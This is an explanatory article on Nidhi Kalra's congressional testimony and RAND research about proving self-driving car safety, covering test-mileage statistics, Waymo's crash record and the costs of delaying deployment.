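# Nidhi Kalra's congressional testimony and public talks on self-driving car safety

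## What did Kalra tell Congress and the public, and when?

Nidhi Kalra testified to the United States Congress three times between November 2016 and May 2017 on the safety of autonomous vehicles, which can drive themselves some or all of the time. Kalra has a PhD in robotics and worked at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit that researches public policy, as a senior information scientist and co-director of its Center for Decision Making Under Uncertainty. By the first hearing, Kalra had been studying autonomous vehicles for ten years.

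At every hearing, Kalra testified that nobody had a practical way to prove an autonomous vehicle safe before large numbers of people used it, and that Americans did not agree on how safe it should be. The vehicles also needed time on real roads to improve, which put other road users at risk in the meantime. Kalra advised letting them onto the roads gradually, as evidence of their safety accumulated. The emphasis varied between hearings, and the first covered much more than crashes.

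### Roads and rules in 2016

US road deaths were rising when Kalra spoke. In 2015, 35,092 people died, and early figures for the first half of 2016 showed a further rise of about 10 percent. Legislators and industry witnesses repeatedly cited a federal estimate that human error is behind 94 percent of crashes, and many took it as the share of crashes that automation could prevent. Kalra cited a similar figure but added that autonomous vehicles might not eliminate all crashes and could cause new ones, for instance through cyberattacks. The share of fatal crashes involving alcohol was given as 41 percent in Kalra's Senate statement and 29 percent in both House statements, which relied on different federal data.

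Few autonomous vehicles were on the road to test these hopes. Kalra (2017) reported in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. By comparison, Americans drive nearly 8 billion miles every day.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, writes and enforces the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), the binding rules on vehicle design, construction and performance. Manufacturers certify their own compliance, and NHTSA does not approve models before they go on sale. The states license drivers and regulate insurance.

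The standards are written for vehicles with human drivers. Paul Brubaker, head of the Alliance for Transportation Innovation, a group that promotes new transport technology, told the Senate that the standards refer to human drivers more than 250 times and that a car without a steering wheel and pedals would violate roughly a third of them. To sell such a car, a manufacturer can ask NHTSA for an exemption, which allows it to sell a limited number of vehicles that do not meet a rule if it provides evidence that they are at least as safe as vehicles that do. In 2017 the limit was 2,500 vehicles a year for each safety-based exemption.

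Rewriting the standards was slower than issuing guidance. Mark Rosekind, then NHTSA's administrator, told senators that recent safety rules had taken six, eight and ten years to complete. In September 2016 NHTSA had instead published voluntary guidance, the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. The agency asked developers to explain how they had addressed 15 safety topics, from cybersecurity to ethics, and offered the states a model policy in the hope of avoiding a patchwork of local rules. It did not specify a test that a vehicle had to pass. Congress was still weighing legislation a year later. The Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Deployment* (2017) described bills that would for the first time give NHTSA new regulatory tools for autonomous vehicles.

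### The Senate, November 2016

The first hearing was on November 16, 2016, before the Senate appropriations subcommittee on transportation, chaired by Susan Collins of Maine. The other witnesses were Rosekind, Brubaker and Deborah Hersman, president of the National Safety Council. This was the broadest of Kalra's three appearances; the prepared statement covered safety, then mobility for people who cannot easily drive, then the economics of transport (transcript in Senate Appropriations Committee, *The Automated and Self-Driving Vehicle Revolution*, 2016).

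Jack Reed, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked Kalra about the millions of Americans who drive for a living. Kalra agreed that autonomous vehicles threatened those jobs and thought freight might be affected first, though a projected shortage of truck drivers could soften the effect. Pressed for a date, Kalra said it would be surprising to see significant autonomy in freight within two or three years, and surprising not to see it within ten.

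Kalra expected insurance premiums to fall in the long run but would not predict how they would change in the short run. She said the national fleet would take years or decades to change over, drivers might rely too heavily on partial automation, and cars full of sensors would cost more to repair. Steve Daines of Montana asked how the technology would cope with gravel, snow and wildlife. Kalra, who comes from North Dakota, answered that developers had to test it in those conditions as well as in sunny Southern California.

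Collins closed by asking every witness how a car should choose between two bad outcomes, such as hitting a tree or a pedestrian. Brubaker thought that good sensors would mostly keep cars out of such situations. Kalra questioned the premise, saying that a person in an emergency reacts without weighing the options. In Kalra's view, the ethical choices that matter in driving are more ordinary and concern how a vehicle distributes risk at every moment. A driver who passes a cyclist decides how much room to leave, and so how much risk to shift from the cyclist to everyone else. An autonomous vehicle would have to make the same decision constantly, and Kalra acknowledged that even ethicists had no settled answer.

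Kalra praised NHTSA's guidance in the same session but said a developer could report on all 15 of its topics and still produce an unsafe vehicle, because no one knew how to prove safety in advance.

### The House, February and May 2017

The House Energy and Commerce subcommittee on digital commerce and consumer protection, led by Robert Latta of Ohio, held the second hearing on February 14, 2017. Kalra was the only one of the five witnesses who did not represent a company. The others were Michael Ableson of General Motors, Anders Karrberg of Volvo, Gill Pratt of the Toyota Research Institute and Joseph Okpaku of the ride-hailing firm Lyft.

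Ableson and Kalra disagreed, though nobody on the panel remarked on it. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Self-Driving Cars* (2018), Ableson said that General Motors had more than 50 self-driving test cars in three cities, and that its test vehicles would yield "statistically significant data" proving them ready to run without a driver. Two witnesses later, Kalra said that there was not yet a practical way to prove safety before consumer use. Both could be right only if General Motors was thinking of a much easier measure than deaths or injuries.

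Kalra's written statement for February dealt only with safety, and its main historical example was the airbag. In 1977 NHTSA estimated that airbags would save about 9,000 lives a year. It later counted 8,369 lives saved in total from 1987 to 2001. That total understates the forecast's accuracy because many cars on the road in those years had no airbags, but even the later rate of 2,000 to 3,000 lives a year is at most a third of the estimate. Early airbags also inflated with enough force to protect an unbelted man, and NHTSA attributed 291 deaths to them between 1990 and July 2008. Children, older people and small women were especially at risk.

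Kalra took several lessons from this history. People should forecast a safety technology's benefits with some humility, partly because users change their behavior in response to it (few had expected seat belt use to rise as much as it did). A device can save lives overall while making some people less safe, and the public may turn against it for that reason. Safety technology can also take decades to spread. Inventors patented airbags in the early 1950s, but the law did not require them in all new cars until the 1999 model year.

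The members asked more practical questions. Frank Pallone of New Jersey raised the problem of Level 3 cars on the industry's 0-to-5 automation scale, which drive themselves but rely on a person to take over at short notice. Kalra said that such cars might increase crashes and that manufacturers could reasonably skip them, as Volvo planned to, but did not think the evidence justified a ban. Kalra also called hacking a very real threat and said that terrorists as well as criminals might exploit it.

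Debbie Dingell of Michigan asked whether allowing more exemptions could serve as an interim measure while NHTSA rewrote its standards. General Motors, Volvo and Lyft said yes. Kalra said "maybe," explaining that an applicant usually has to argue that its vehicle is at least as safe as one that meets the standards, and that there was no way to show this for a self-driving car. Pratt said that Toyota shared the concern. Members could submit written questions after the hearing, but the House Energy and Commerce Committee recorded no reply from Kalra.

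Kalra testified again on May 18, 2017, before the House appropriations subcommittee on transportation, chaired by Mario Diaz-Balart of Florida. This was probably the session on "Emerging Transportation Technologies" in the House Appropriations Committee's *Departments of Transportation, and Housing and Urban Development, and Related Agencies Appropriations*. *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, the written testimony (Kalra, 2017), condensed the February argument and combined it with the mobility section of the Senate statement. It also added a response to a proposal then under consideration. Developers wanted the exemption limit raised from 2,500 vehicles a year to as many as 100,000, which Kalra called risky, suggesting that the limit be raised in two stages.

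### Mobility and market distortions

Two of Kalra's three testimonies gave about as much space to people who lack transport as to crashes. The main example was older Americans. Kalra told the Senate that their number would grow from 48 million in 2015 to 74 million in 2030, and that 80 percent of adults over 65 live in places where they depend on a car. Drivers over 85 were almost four times as likely to die in a crash as those aged 55 to 64, but giving up driving nearly doubles the risk of increased depressive symptoms. Kalra also pointed to teenagers, people with disabilities (65 percent of whom drive, compared with 88 percent of others), and households below the poverty line (about 24 percent of which own no vehicle).

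Autonomous vehicles would help these groups, Kalra argued, only if they were affordable, available and accessible.

- **Affordable.** A privately owned autonomous vehicle would at first cost more than an ordinary car, so Kalra looked to shared vehicles that passengers pay for by the trip. Some estimates put their cost per mile 30 to 90 percent below that of owning a conventional car or taking a taxi.
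- **Available.** Taxis and shared cars are scarce in small towns and poor urban areas. Lower costs might change that, but only if operators actually went there.
- **Accessible.** Vehicles and booking systems would have to work for people with disabilities, and for people without a smartphone or a credit card.

The cost estimates are the weakest part of this argument. They came from a 2013 Columbia University study and a 2015 analysis by the investment firm ARK Invest, which projected costs for a service that barely existed. The point about availability had better support, some of it from Kalra's fellow witnesses, whose companies' plans would not have reached rural pensioners soon. In February, Karrberg said Volvo would begin with commuters because it saw the greatest benefit and interest there, and Ableson said General Motors would start in cities.

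Kalra proposed subsidies and other incentives for serving these groups, links to public transit, and an extension of existing fare discounts. The November statement described "a clear and essential role for sound policy." The May version was less emphatic, presenting much the same measures as options for policymakers who chose to make mobility a priority.

Kalra gave her advice on market distortions only in the Senate. It rests on externalities, the uncompensated costs or benefits that one person's choice has for others. Safety was her main example. Many states set minimum liability insurance for drivers at $30,000 or less, far below the cost of a serious injury, so a dangerous driver pays for only part of the harm. Similarly, the buyer of a very safe car pays the full price while much of the benefit goes to pedestrians and other drivers. Very safe autonomous vehicles could therefore sell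 poorly even if they are technically possible.

Automation could ease congestion or make it worse. Autonomous cars could travel closer together and crash less, which would free up road space. They would also make driving cheaper and less tedious, so people might drive more, live farther from work and abandon public transit. Kalra thought the net effect was impossible to predict and recommended getting prices right, for example through congestion pricing, a fee for driving at peak hours. Kalra saw an opportunity because consumers had not yet formed expectations about what autonomous travel should cost, and noted that riders had generally accepted higher rush-hour fares from ride-hailing companies. But any such fee would have to cover all cars, and most motorists had long been used to paying nothing extra at peak times, a political obstacle that the new technology did not remove.

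### Articles, talks and interviews

Kalra began making the public case before the hearings. In January 2015, Kalra predicted in *To Hit the Road, Driverless Cars Must Be Safe, Not Perfect* (Kalra, 2015) that some automakers would have cars on the road by 2020 that drive themselves at least some of the time, and that cars without a steering wheel would come later. The piece ended more urgently than any of the testimony: "Relying on human drivers any longer than we must is just too risky."

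In 2016, Kalra wrote another commentary and spoke at RAND's "Politics Aside" event. Only the slides survive from a talk Kalra gave at a symposium in 2017. In them, Kalra asked how safe the vehicles should be, how anyone could know, and how to make good policy when the first two answers are uncertain. Kalra also wrote a RAND paper on exemptions with Laura Fraade-Blanar, *Autonomous Vehicles and Federal Safety Standards*, and gave press interviews in late 2017.

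### The Nuro disclosure

At the Senate hearing and again in February, Kalra disclosed having a spouse who had co-founded an autonomous vehicle start-up in Silicon Valley, and told members that the spouse's work and the testimony did not affect each other. Kalra's written statements for November and May identified the spouse as David Ferguson and the company as Nuro. Ferguson was Nuro's co-founder and president, and had earlier been a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project.

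The interest was real because a young developer stood to gain from early access to public roads, which Kalra favored. Other parts of the advice went against such a company's likely interests. Kalra wanted safety tests to be independently validated and companies to share driving data with competitors, and warned Congress against increasing exemptions rapidly. RAND's subject experts and quality assurance staff reviewed the Senate and May statements, but all three written testimonies presented the opinions as Kalra's alone, not those of RAND or its sponsors.

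## Why did Kalra say safety could not be proved before deployment?

Kalra told the House in February 2017 that a road test would demonstrate an autonomous vehicle's basic skill but not its safety. A person can get a license by performing a set of maneuvers in ordinary traffic while an examiner watches, although some who pass go on to drive badly. To prove a vehicle safe, a tester would have to try it in the full range of conditions it will meet. Kalra had told senators that there were too many conditions to test them all, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. She did not explain why people accept weaker evidence for human drivers. The reason is probably that an examiner can assume any adult recognizes a child or an ambulance, but cannot assume the same of a machine.

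Developers therefore drive their vehicles in real traffic and count what goes wrong. A trained operator usually sits ready to take over, and engineers later work out whether the car would have crashed if the operator had not taken over. Kalra considered this method statistically sound but far too slow, because serious crashes are rare per mile driven. In 2015, the US had 1.12 traffic deaths and 78 injuries per 100 million miles.

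### The mileage calculation

Kalra's numbers came from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report she wrote with Susan Paddock. The report starts with the most favorable case, a fleet that never kills anyone during testing.

Suppose the fatality rate is F deaths per mile. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − F, and the chance of driving n such miles in a row is (1 − F)ⁿ. If that chance is only 5 percent, a fleet that has in fact driven n miles without a death probably has a lower rate than F, and testers can say so with 95 percent confidence. For any confidence level C, and a very small F, the distance is

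n = −ln(1 − C) / F

At 95 percent confidence, the required mileage is about 3 divided by the death rate. A rate of 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 267 million miles. Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 rate of 1.09 and got 275 million. They imagined a fleet of 100 test cars, larger than any that they knew of, driving day and night all year at an average of 25 miles per hour. The fleet would cover about 22 million miles a year and need 12.5 years to reach 275 million.

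The distance required depends heavily on the confidence level. The auto industry sometimes accepts 50 percent confidence for vehicle components, which would cut the distance to about 64 million miles, while 99 percent would raise it to about 422 million.

The 5 billion miles that Kalra quoted to the Senate answer a harder question. Here the vehicles do kill people, but 20 percent less often than human drivers, and testers have to show that the difference is not luck. Kalra and Paddock's formula is

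n = λ × (z / (H − λ))²

where H is the human fatality rate, λ is the vehicles' rate and z is 1.645, the standard multiplier for 95 percent confidence in a one-sided test. With H at 1.09 and λ at 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, n comes to 4.97 billion miles, or about 225 years for the 100 cars.

Even with this much driving, a fleet that really was 20 percent safer would have only an even chance of passing, because random variation would make its record look too weak about half the time. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real difference the power of a test. To raise the power from 50 to 80 percent, Kalra and Paddock added 0.842 to z, which increased the required distance to 11.3 billion miles and the time to 518 years.

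The formula squares the difference between the two rates, so small improvements are extremely hard to confirm. At 80 percent power, the test would take 215 billion miles if the vehicles were only 5 percent safer and about 1.1 billion if they halved the fatality rate. The same comparison for reported injuries would take about a seventieth of the distance, because they are about 70 times as frequent as deaths.

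| What testers want to show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, after a perfect record | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The vehicles' own rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20 percent below the human rate, at 80 percent power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

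The comparison formula is inaccurate for very safe vehicles. It gives about 70 million miles for a fleet with a 90 percent lower fatality rate, but even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive 275 million miles to demonstrate its safety with 95 percent confidence. The formula relies on an approximation that Kalra and Paddock recommended only where testers expect more than 30 events, and here the expected number of deaths is less than one. Such vehicles therefore need more test miles than Kalra and Paddock's chart suggests, which strengthens their argument.

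They also treated the human fatality rate as fixed and exactly known, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Accounting for that uncertainty would require even more test driving. But a regulator who required only that the vehicles not be much worse than human drivers could accept fewer miles.

Some engineers thought the report had counted the wrong event. On a mailing list about system safety, Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, proposed counting crashes, since seat belts and airbags will still keep many crashes from becoming fatal when no human is driving. A hundred cars covering 10,000 miles each would then be enough. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the cars must meet the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers. The proposal also requires a fleet with no crashes at all,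 and its results apply to deaths only if driverless crashes are no more severe than ordinary ones.

Another objection is that road miles add to confidence that engineers already have. A co-author of a City, University of London paper on the problem made this argument in a December 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, on the grounds that nobody develops a car without extensive precautions. Taking that earlier confidence into account is more realistic, but it does not make test-driving sufficient. The co-author conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on the confidence people had before it.

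### Google's record, shadow mode and ISO 26262

Kalra used Google's 1.3 million autonomous miles as an example. The cars had been in 11 crashes. Two caused injuries, none caused a death, and seven were too minor to require a report to the Department of Motor Vehicles. Researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute found that the fleet might have fewer property-damage crashes than human drivers. They could conclude nothing about injuries or deaths because, at national rates, human drivers would cause only about one reported injury and 0.014 deaths over that distance.

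Kalra saw more promise in partial simulation. Tesla had announced that its new cars would carry the hardware for full autonomy and run it in "shadow" mode. In this mode, a person drives while the software makes decisions as if it were in control, and engineers compare the two sets of decisions to find errors. With a large fleet of customers' cars, a developer could gather as much data in weeks or months as a test fleet would in decades, without exposing anyone to the software's mistakes. Kalra cautioned that no one had yet validated the method, that it might be expensive, and that it might not be available to companies without ordinary cars on the road. Another limitation is that the car never carries out the software's decisions, so other road users never react to them and engineers have to infer what would have happened next.

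Kalra was more doubtful about existing standards for functional safety, which is a system's ability to respond correctly to its inputs and handle failures. The main one for cars is ISO 26262, an international standard for electrical and electronic systems. ISO 26262 assumes that a human driver can ultimately correct errors, which does not hold for a car without one. It also works best where engineers can specify a system's inputs and outputs precisely, and they probably cannot do this for the large volume of varied data from a car's sensors. Finally, autonomous vehicles depend on machine learning, in which software derives rules from data, and those rules are often hard to interpret or check. Kalra thought such standards could still help if engineers adapted them.

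Toyota's Gill Pratt, who spoke next at the February hearing, agreed that physical testing would probably not be enough, but for a different reason. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's record, he said that "all testing miles are not created equal" and that developers should concentrate on difficult driving situations. Kalra and Paddock's calculation treats all miles alike, so a company could in principle reach a high total on easy roads. Pratt also wanted billions of simulated miles, which regulators would accept as equivalent to real ones if developers could show that the simulation was valid.

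That condition is hard to meet for fatal crashes, because validating a simulator requires checking its predictions against real events, and real fatal crashes are scarce. Pratt's approach is better suited to finding faults than to proving a fatality rate. Kalra listed simulation among the methods worth developing, and said that the race to build the vehicles needed "a parallel race" to develop ways of demonstrating and managing their safety.

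### Waymo's injury record

Kalra expected the problem to shrink once many people used the vehicles. She told the Senate that, because Americans drive so much, "we may know very quickly how safe they are" after wide deployment. In an earlier RAND commentary, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), she had written that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks, while 100 cars would need more than 12 years.

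Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, has come closest to testing this prediction. In early 2023, Waymo (2023) reported on its first million miles without a human driver, which included two collisions serious enough to report to the police. By the end of June 2026, the total had reached 271.3 million miles, according to Waymo's public data page. Waymo calculates that over that distance its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had in the same places, or 841 fewer. It also calculates that they had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, about 3 instead of the 58 expected at the human rate.

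These results depend on the human benchmark. Waymo calculates it from police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figures because federal researchers estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. This adjustment favors Waymo, but without it the reduction would still be about 74 percent. Airbag deployments, which Waymo does not adjust, were also 82 percent lower.

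A driverless car has no driver to injure, and sometimes no passengers either. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to everyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that its airbags inflate even when the car is empty. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. A separate study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, found 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims even when compared with human-driven cars of recent model years. A benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would be harder to beat, but Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to build one.

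The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, published its own comparison in July 2026. It covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 percent (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The reduction varied widely by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reported reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and only 35 percent in San Francisco. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) described Austin as an exception.

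The cities rank differently in Waymo's own figures, where San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes, at 90 percent. The two studies count different events, which may explain part of the difference, but the benchmark probably matters too. Waymo's injury-crash rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix (0.67 and 0.56 per million miles), while its human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco (6.71 against 1.95). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, raised a related doubt about the institute's comparison, because crash data on human drivers are easy to get while the same data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through.

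Waymo's cars still probably injure people less often than human drivers do, because the difference is large and appears in both studies. Kalra's prediction has therefore held for injuries, and after far less driving than she had in mind, since Americans drive 271 million miles in under an hour. The finding applies to one company's cars, which drive on city streets without much snow and get advice from remote staff in unusual situations. It also combines several generations of software, because splitting the data by version would leave too few miles for each.

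### What the data can say about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths. Waymo says on its data page that it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference, as Kalra and Paddock's formulas would suggest. At 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. A fleet that drove that far with no deaths would only just have passed the required 267 million miles. By the report's formula for a record that includes deaths, one death would raise the requirement to about 424 million miles, and two would raise it to about 562 million.

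The national death rate is a rough benchmark here. It includes freeways and rural roads, and it counts a death in a two-car collision once against the miles of all drivers. A company that counts every crash involving its cars would count that whole death against its own miles. A fair benchmark would adjust for this, which would somewhat reduce the distance the cars must drive to prove their safety.

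In the meantime, Waymo relies partly on the kind of evidence Pratt recommended. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of each human driver. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Because people had caused these crashes, the simulations cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

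Waymo reported in 2026 that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, about ten times the pace of Kalra and Paddock's imaginary fleet. At that rate it would pass 562 million miles before the end of 2027. But it would need more than 20 years to drive the 5 billion miles in Kalra's Senate example, which assumed cars only 20 percent less deadly than human drivers.

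## How safe did Kalra think the cars should be?

In February 2017, Kalra testified to Congress that Americans did not agree on how safe an autonomous vehicle should be. Some people wanted all risk eliminated because they thought machines, unlike humans, should not be allowed to make mistakes. Kalra rejected that standard but described the disagreement as "a genuine expression of Americans' different values and beliefs." Even perfect safety data would therefore not have been enough for Congress to decide when to allow the cars on the roads.

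Kalra said it "seems sensible" to allow vehicles "judged safer than the average human driver." She offered this as a judgment, not a research finding. The word "judged" leaves room for evidence short of proof, since nobody could prove the cars were safer before they were in wide use. Her standard means not waiting for nearly perfect cars, because human drivers would keep causing crashes in the meantime, but it also excludes cars that are more dangerous than the average driver.

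She then raised a more permissive option without endorsing it. She wrote that an argument could be made for allowing cars that are not yet as safe as the average driver, if early use helps developers improve them quickly. The cars might then match human drivers sooner and save more lives in the long run. Other benefits, such as free time for passengers, might also outweigh some extra risk. In a 2016 commentary republished by RAND, Kalra had pointed out that people already accept some danger every time they travel by car. That is a fair point about passengers, but pedestrians would share the extra risk without gaining the free time.

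### Fleet learning and teenage drivers

The case for early use depends on how the cars learn. When a person makes a mistake at the wheel, usually only that person learns from it, but a developer can use one car's mistake to improve the software in every car it has on the road. Tesla calls this fleet learning. Kalra argued that more miles, and more varied ones, give the software more to learn from. A rule that kept cars off the roads until they were nearly perfect might prevent them from ever becoming that good.

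Her main example was Google, whose test cars disengaged from autonomous mode about once every 600 miles in the last quarter of 2014 and once every 2,800 miles a year later. Kalra warned in a footnote that disengagements are a poor measure of safety, since test drivers may apply different standards of risk. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Toyota's Gill Pratt complained that California's publication of these figures tempted companies to test on easy roads. Michael Ableson of General Motors disagreed. Google made its progress with trained operators in a small test fleet, so its example is evidence that experience helps, but not that consumers have to provide it.

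Early users and the people around them bear the risks of this learning, while later users benefit. Kalra compared the cars to teenage drivers, who need practice to drive well but endanger themselves and others while they get it. Society limits that danger with a minimum driving age and restrictions on learner's permits, and Kalra thought autonomous vehicles might need similar limits.

The comparison with teenage drivers understates the cars' potential to improve, because each generation of teenagers starts from scratch and a fleet does not. It also understates their risk, because a software fault can affect a whole fleet at once, while a teenager's bad habit affects one car. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, gave a defective update and a power cut that disables traffic signals as examples of problems that can affect many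 cars at once.

Kalra also warned against introducing the cars too early. If they were demonstrably unsafe, few people would buy them and the public might demand their removal, which would deprive developers of the experience they needed. Something like this happened to Cruise, a robotaxi company that suspended its operations after a crash in San Francisco in October 2023, although the rest of the industry carried on.

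### The airbag precedent

Kalra cited airbags as evidence that forecasts go wrong and that people get hurt while a technology improves. Airbags saved far fewer lives than NHTSA had forecast in 1977. Few Americans wore seat belts in the 1970s, and manufacturers marketed airbags as a replacement for them. When belt use later rose, there were fewer lives left for airbags to save. Kalra thought autonomous vehicles could also save fewer lives than forecast, because driver-assistance features might provide much of the benefit first, or pedestrians might grow careless if they expected every car to stop.

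Early airbags killed some people. Kalra told the committee that the force of one could have "killed someone like me," and that engineers learned this only by putting airbags on the road.

Airbags have saved tens of thousands of lives overall, but many people objected to them because they believed that airbags saved healthy adults at the expense of children and the elderly. Kalra concluded that the distribution of risk matters as well as the total, especially where the harm looks avoidable. A car could meet the average-driver threshold while making the roads more dangerous for pedestrians, but Kalra did not adjust the threshold to account for this.

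The history of airbags also offers an argument against delay. The technology was reasonably mature by the early 1970s, but most manufacturers resisted a requirement, partly because they feared liability. Kalra estimated that airbags might have prevented thousands of deaths in the decades before the law required them.

### *The Enemy of Good*

In November 2017 Kalra and David Groves, a RAND colleague, published *The Enemy of Good*, a report that estimated the harm from waiting for safer cars. It compared a policy of allowing the cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer.

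Kalra and Groves (2017) described the method in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*. The user chooses how fast travel grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, how quickly people adopt autonomous cars, whether they drive more as a result, how safe those cars are at first and later, and whether older ones can be upgraded. The model estimates deaths each year with and without autonomous vehicles. It does not predict the inputs, so Kalra and Groves ran it on about 500 combinations.

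A simplified version, which holds total travel fixed, shows what drives the results:

lives saved in a year = D × s × g

Here D is the number of deaths expected without autonomous vehicles, s is the share of miles they drive, and g is the fraction by which they are safer than human drivers. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If autonomous vehicles drove 10 percent of miles and were 10 percent safer, they would save about 370 lives a year. If they drove 80 percent of miles and were 90 percent safer, they would save about 26,600. The total saved over several decades therefore depends mostly on how soon the country reaches the second scenario. Kalra made the same point in a radio interview with Gerbis, *Waiting For Perfect Self-Driving Cars Could Cost Lives*, where she said that much of the saving comes from reaching the 90 percent level years earlier.

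RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) set out two of the scenarios in detail.

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10 percent better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Cars drive 80 percent of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

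The gap is 520,000 lives. Most of it in this example comes from giving adoption a 20-year head start, and faster learning explains less of it than the publicity suggested. From 2040 onward, the cars are about equally safe in both scenarios, which differ only in how many people use them. If adoption and improvement both follow straight lines, the simplified formula gives almost the same ratio between the two totals, and about 70 percent of the gap arises after 2040.

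Across the 500 scenarios, introducing the cars early saved more lives than waiting in most cases over the short term and in all cases over the long term. In the worst cases, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. Early introduction could lead to more deaths than waiting in the short term if, for example, the cars encouraged people to travel more. A car that is 10 percent safer per mile causes more deaths overall if its owner drives over 11 percent farther.

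Waiting did little harm only if the cars improved rapidly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible. They also left open the question of how anyone would know that a car had reached the threshold. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, detecting a 10 percent reduction in deaths with 80 percent power would take about 51 billion miles of driving. Kalra acknowledged that the question of how to know was unanswered, telling RAND that "we're really onto something" once someone could answer it too.

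### A firmer public message

RAND's press release, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), was more forceful than the testimony. Kalra now called it sensible to allow cars that were "just moderately safer" than a human driver, and said that waiting for near perfection would cause many thousands of needless deaths. She told Gerbis that "a more aggressive stance" on deployment seemed worthwhile. The threshold had hardly moved, since 10 percent better than average is still close to average. But the argument now included an estimate of the deaths caused by waiting, and the headline figure of hundreds of thousands of lives depended on inputs that the model did not predict.

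The firmness of Kalra's message varied over the years. In 2015 Kalra wrote without hedging that once driverless cars were safer than the average driver, "we should let them hit the road." The 2016 commentary used the more cautious phrase "seems sensible" and listed drawbacks, including one that the February testimony left out, that manufacturers might make their cars only as safe as the rule required. In *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles Amid Uncertainty*, the slides for the 2017 symposium talk, Kalra marked the question of how safe the cars should be as "Uncertain."

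Kalra kept some of that caution in November. On the day of the press release, RAND quoted her as saying that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life. She said the right answer was "probably somewhere in between" cars that are just better than average and nearly perfect ones. This standard is more demanding than the one in the press release and fits her testimony better.

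### How much safer would the public want?

At the February hearing, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky asked the witnesses from General Motors, Volvo and Toyota, but not Kalra, how safe the cars had to be. Ableson thought they should be better than human drivers by some agreed measure. Pratt doubted that this would satisfy people, because they can imagine making another driver's mistake but feel much less sympathy for a machine. He suggested that the cars might have to beat human performance by some "safety factor," whose size nobody knew. He asked whether the public would accept machines causing 34,999 deaths a year if human drivers caused 35,000.

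Groves conceded in *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* that society might be less tolerant of machines' mistakes. He argued that if people could accept some mistakes, as long as there were fewer than human drivers make, they would get safer roads now and faster improvement. This is a reason for the public to accept the cars, but Pratt had asked whether it would accept them. The model can't be used to predict that, because the rate of adoption is one of its assumptions.

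Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues that tried to measure the safety factor. It found that people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that cars would have to be a hundred times as safe to be broadly acceptable. Four times as safe means 75 percent fewer deaths, which is the standard in the stricter policy that Kalra and Groves found would lead to more deaths overall. If buyers insist on that standard, a more permissive rule will achieve little. But the study asked people about hypothetical cars, and their answers may change once they have ridden in self-driving cars.

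The lower figure now looks achievable. Waymo's cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which makes them between five and six times as safe on that measure. *Ten Times Safer*, an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes, defends even a tenfold standard as reasonable given Waymo's results, though by those figures the company meets it only for serious injuries.

In a later survey, RAND researchers found that crash rates were among the most compelling kinds of evidence, and that people preferred to hear from federal, state and local government rather than from companies or from friends and family. Groups also differed in how they saw the risks and benefits, much as Kalra had told Congress.

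### Which human driver?

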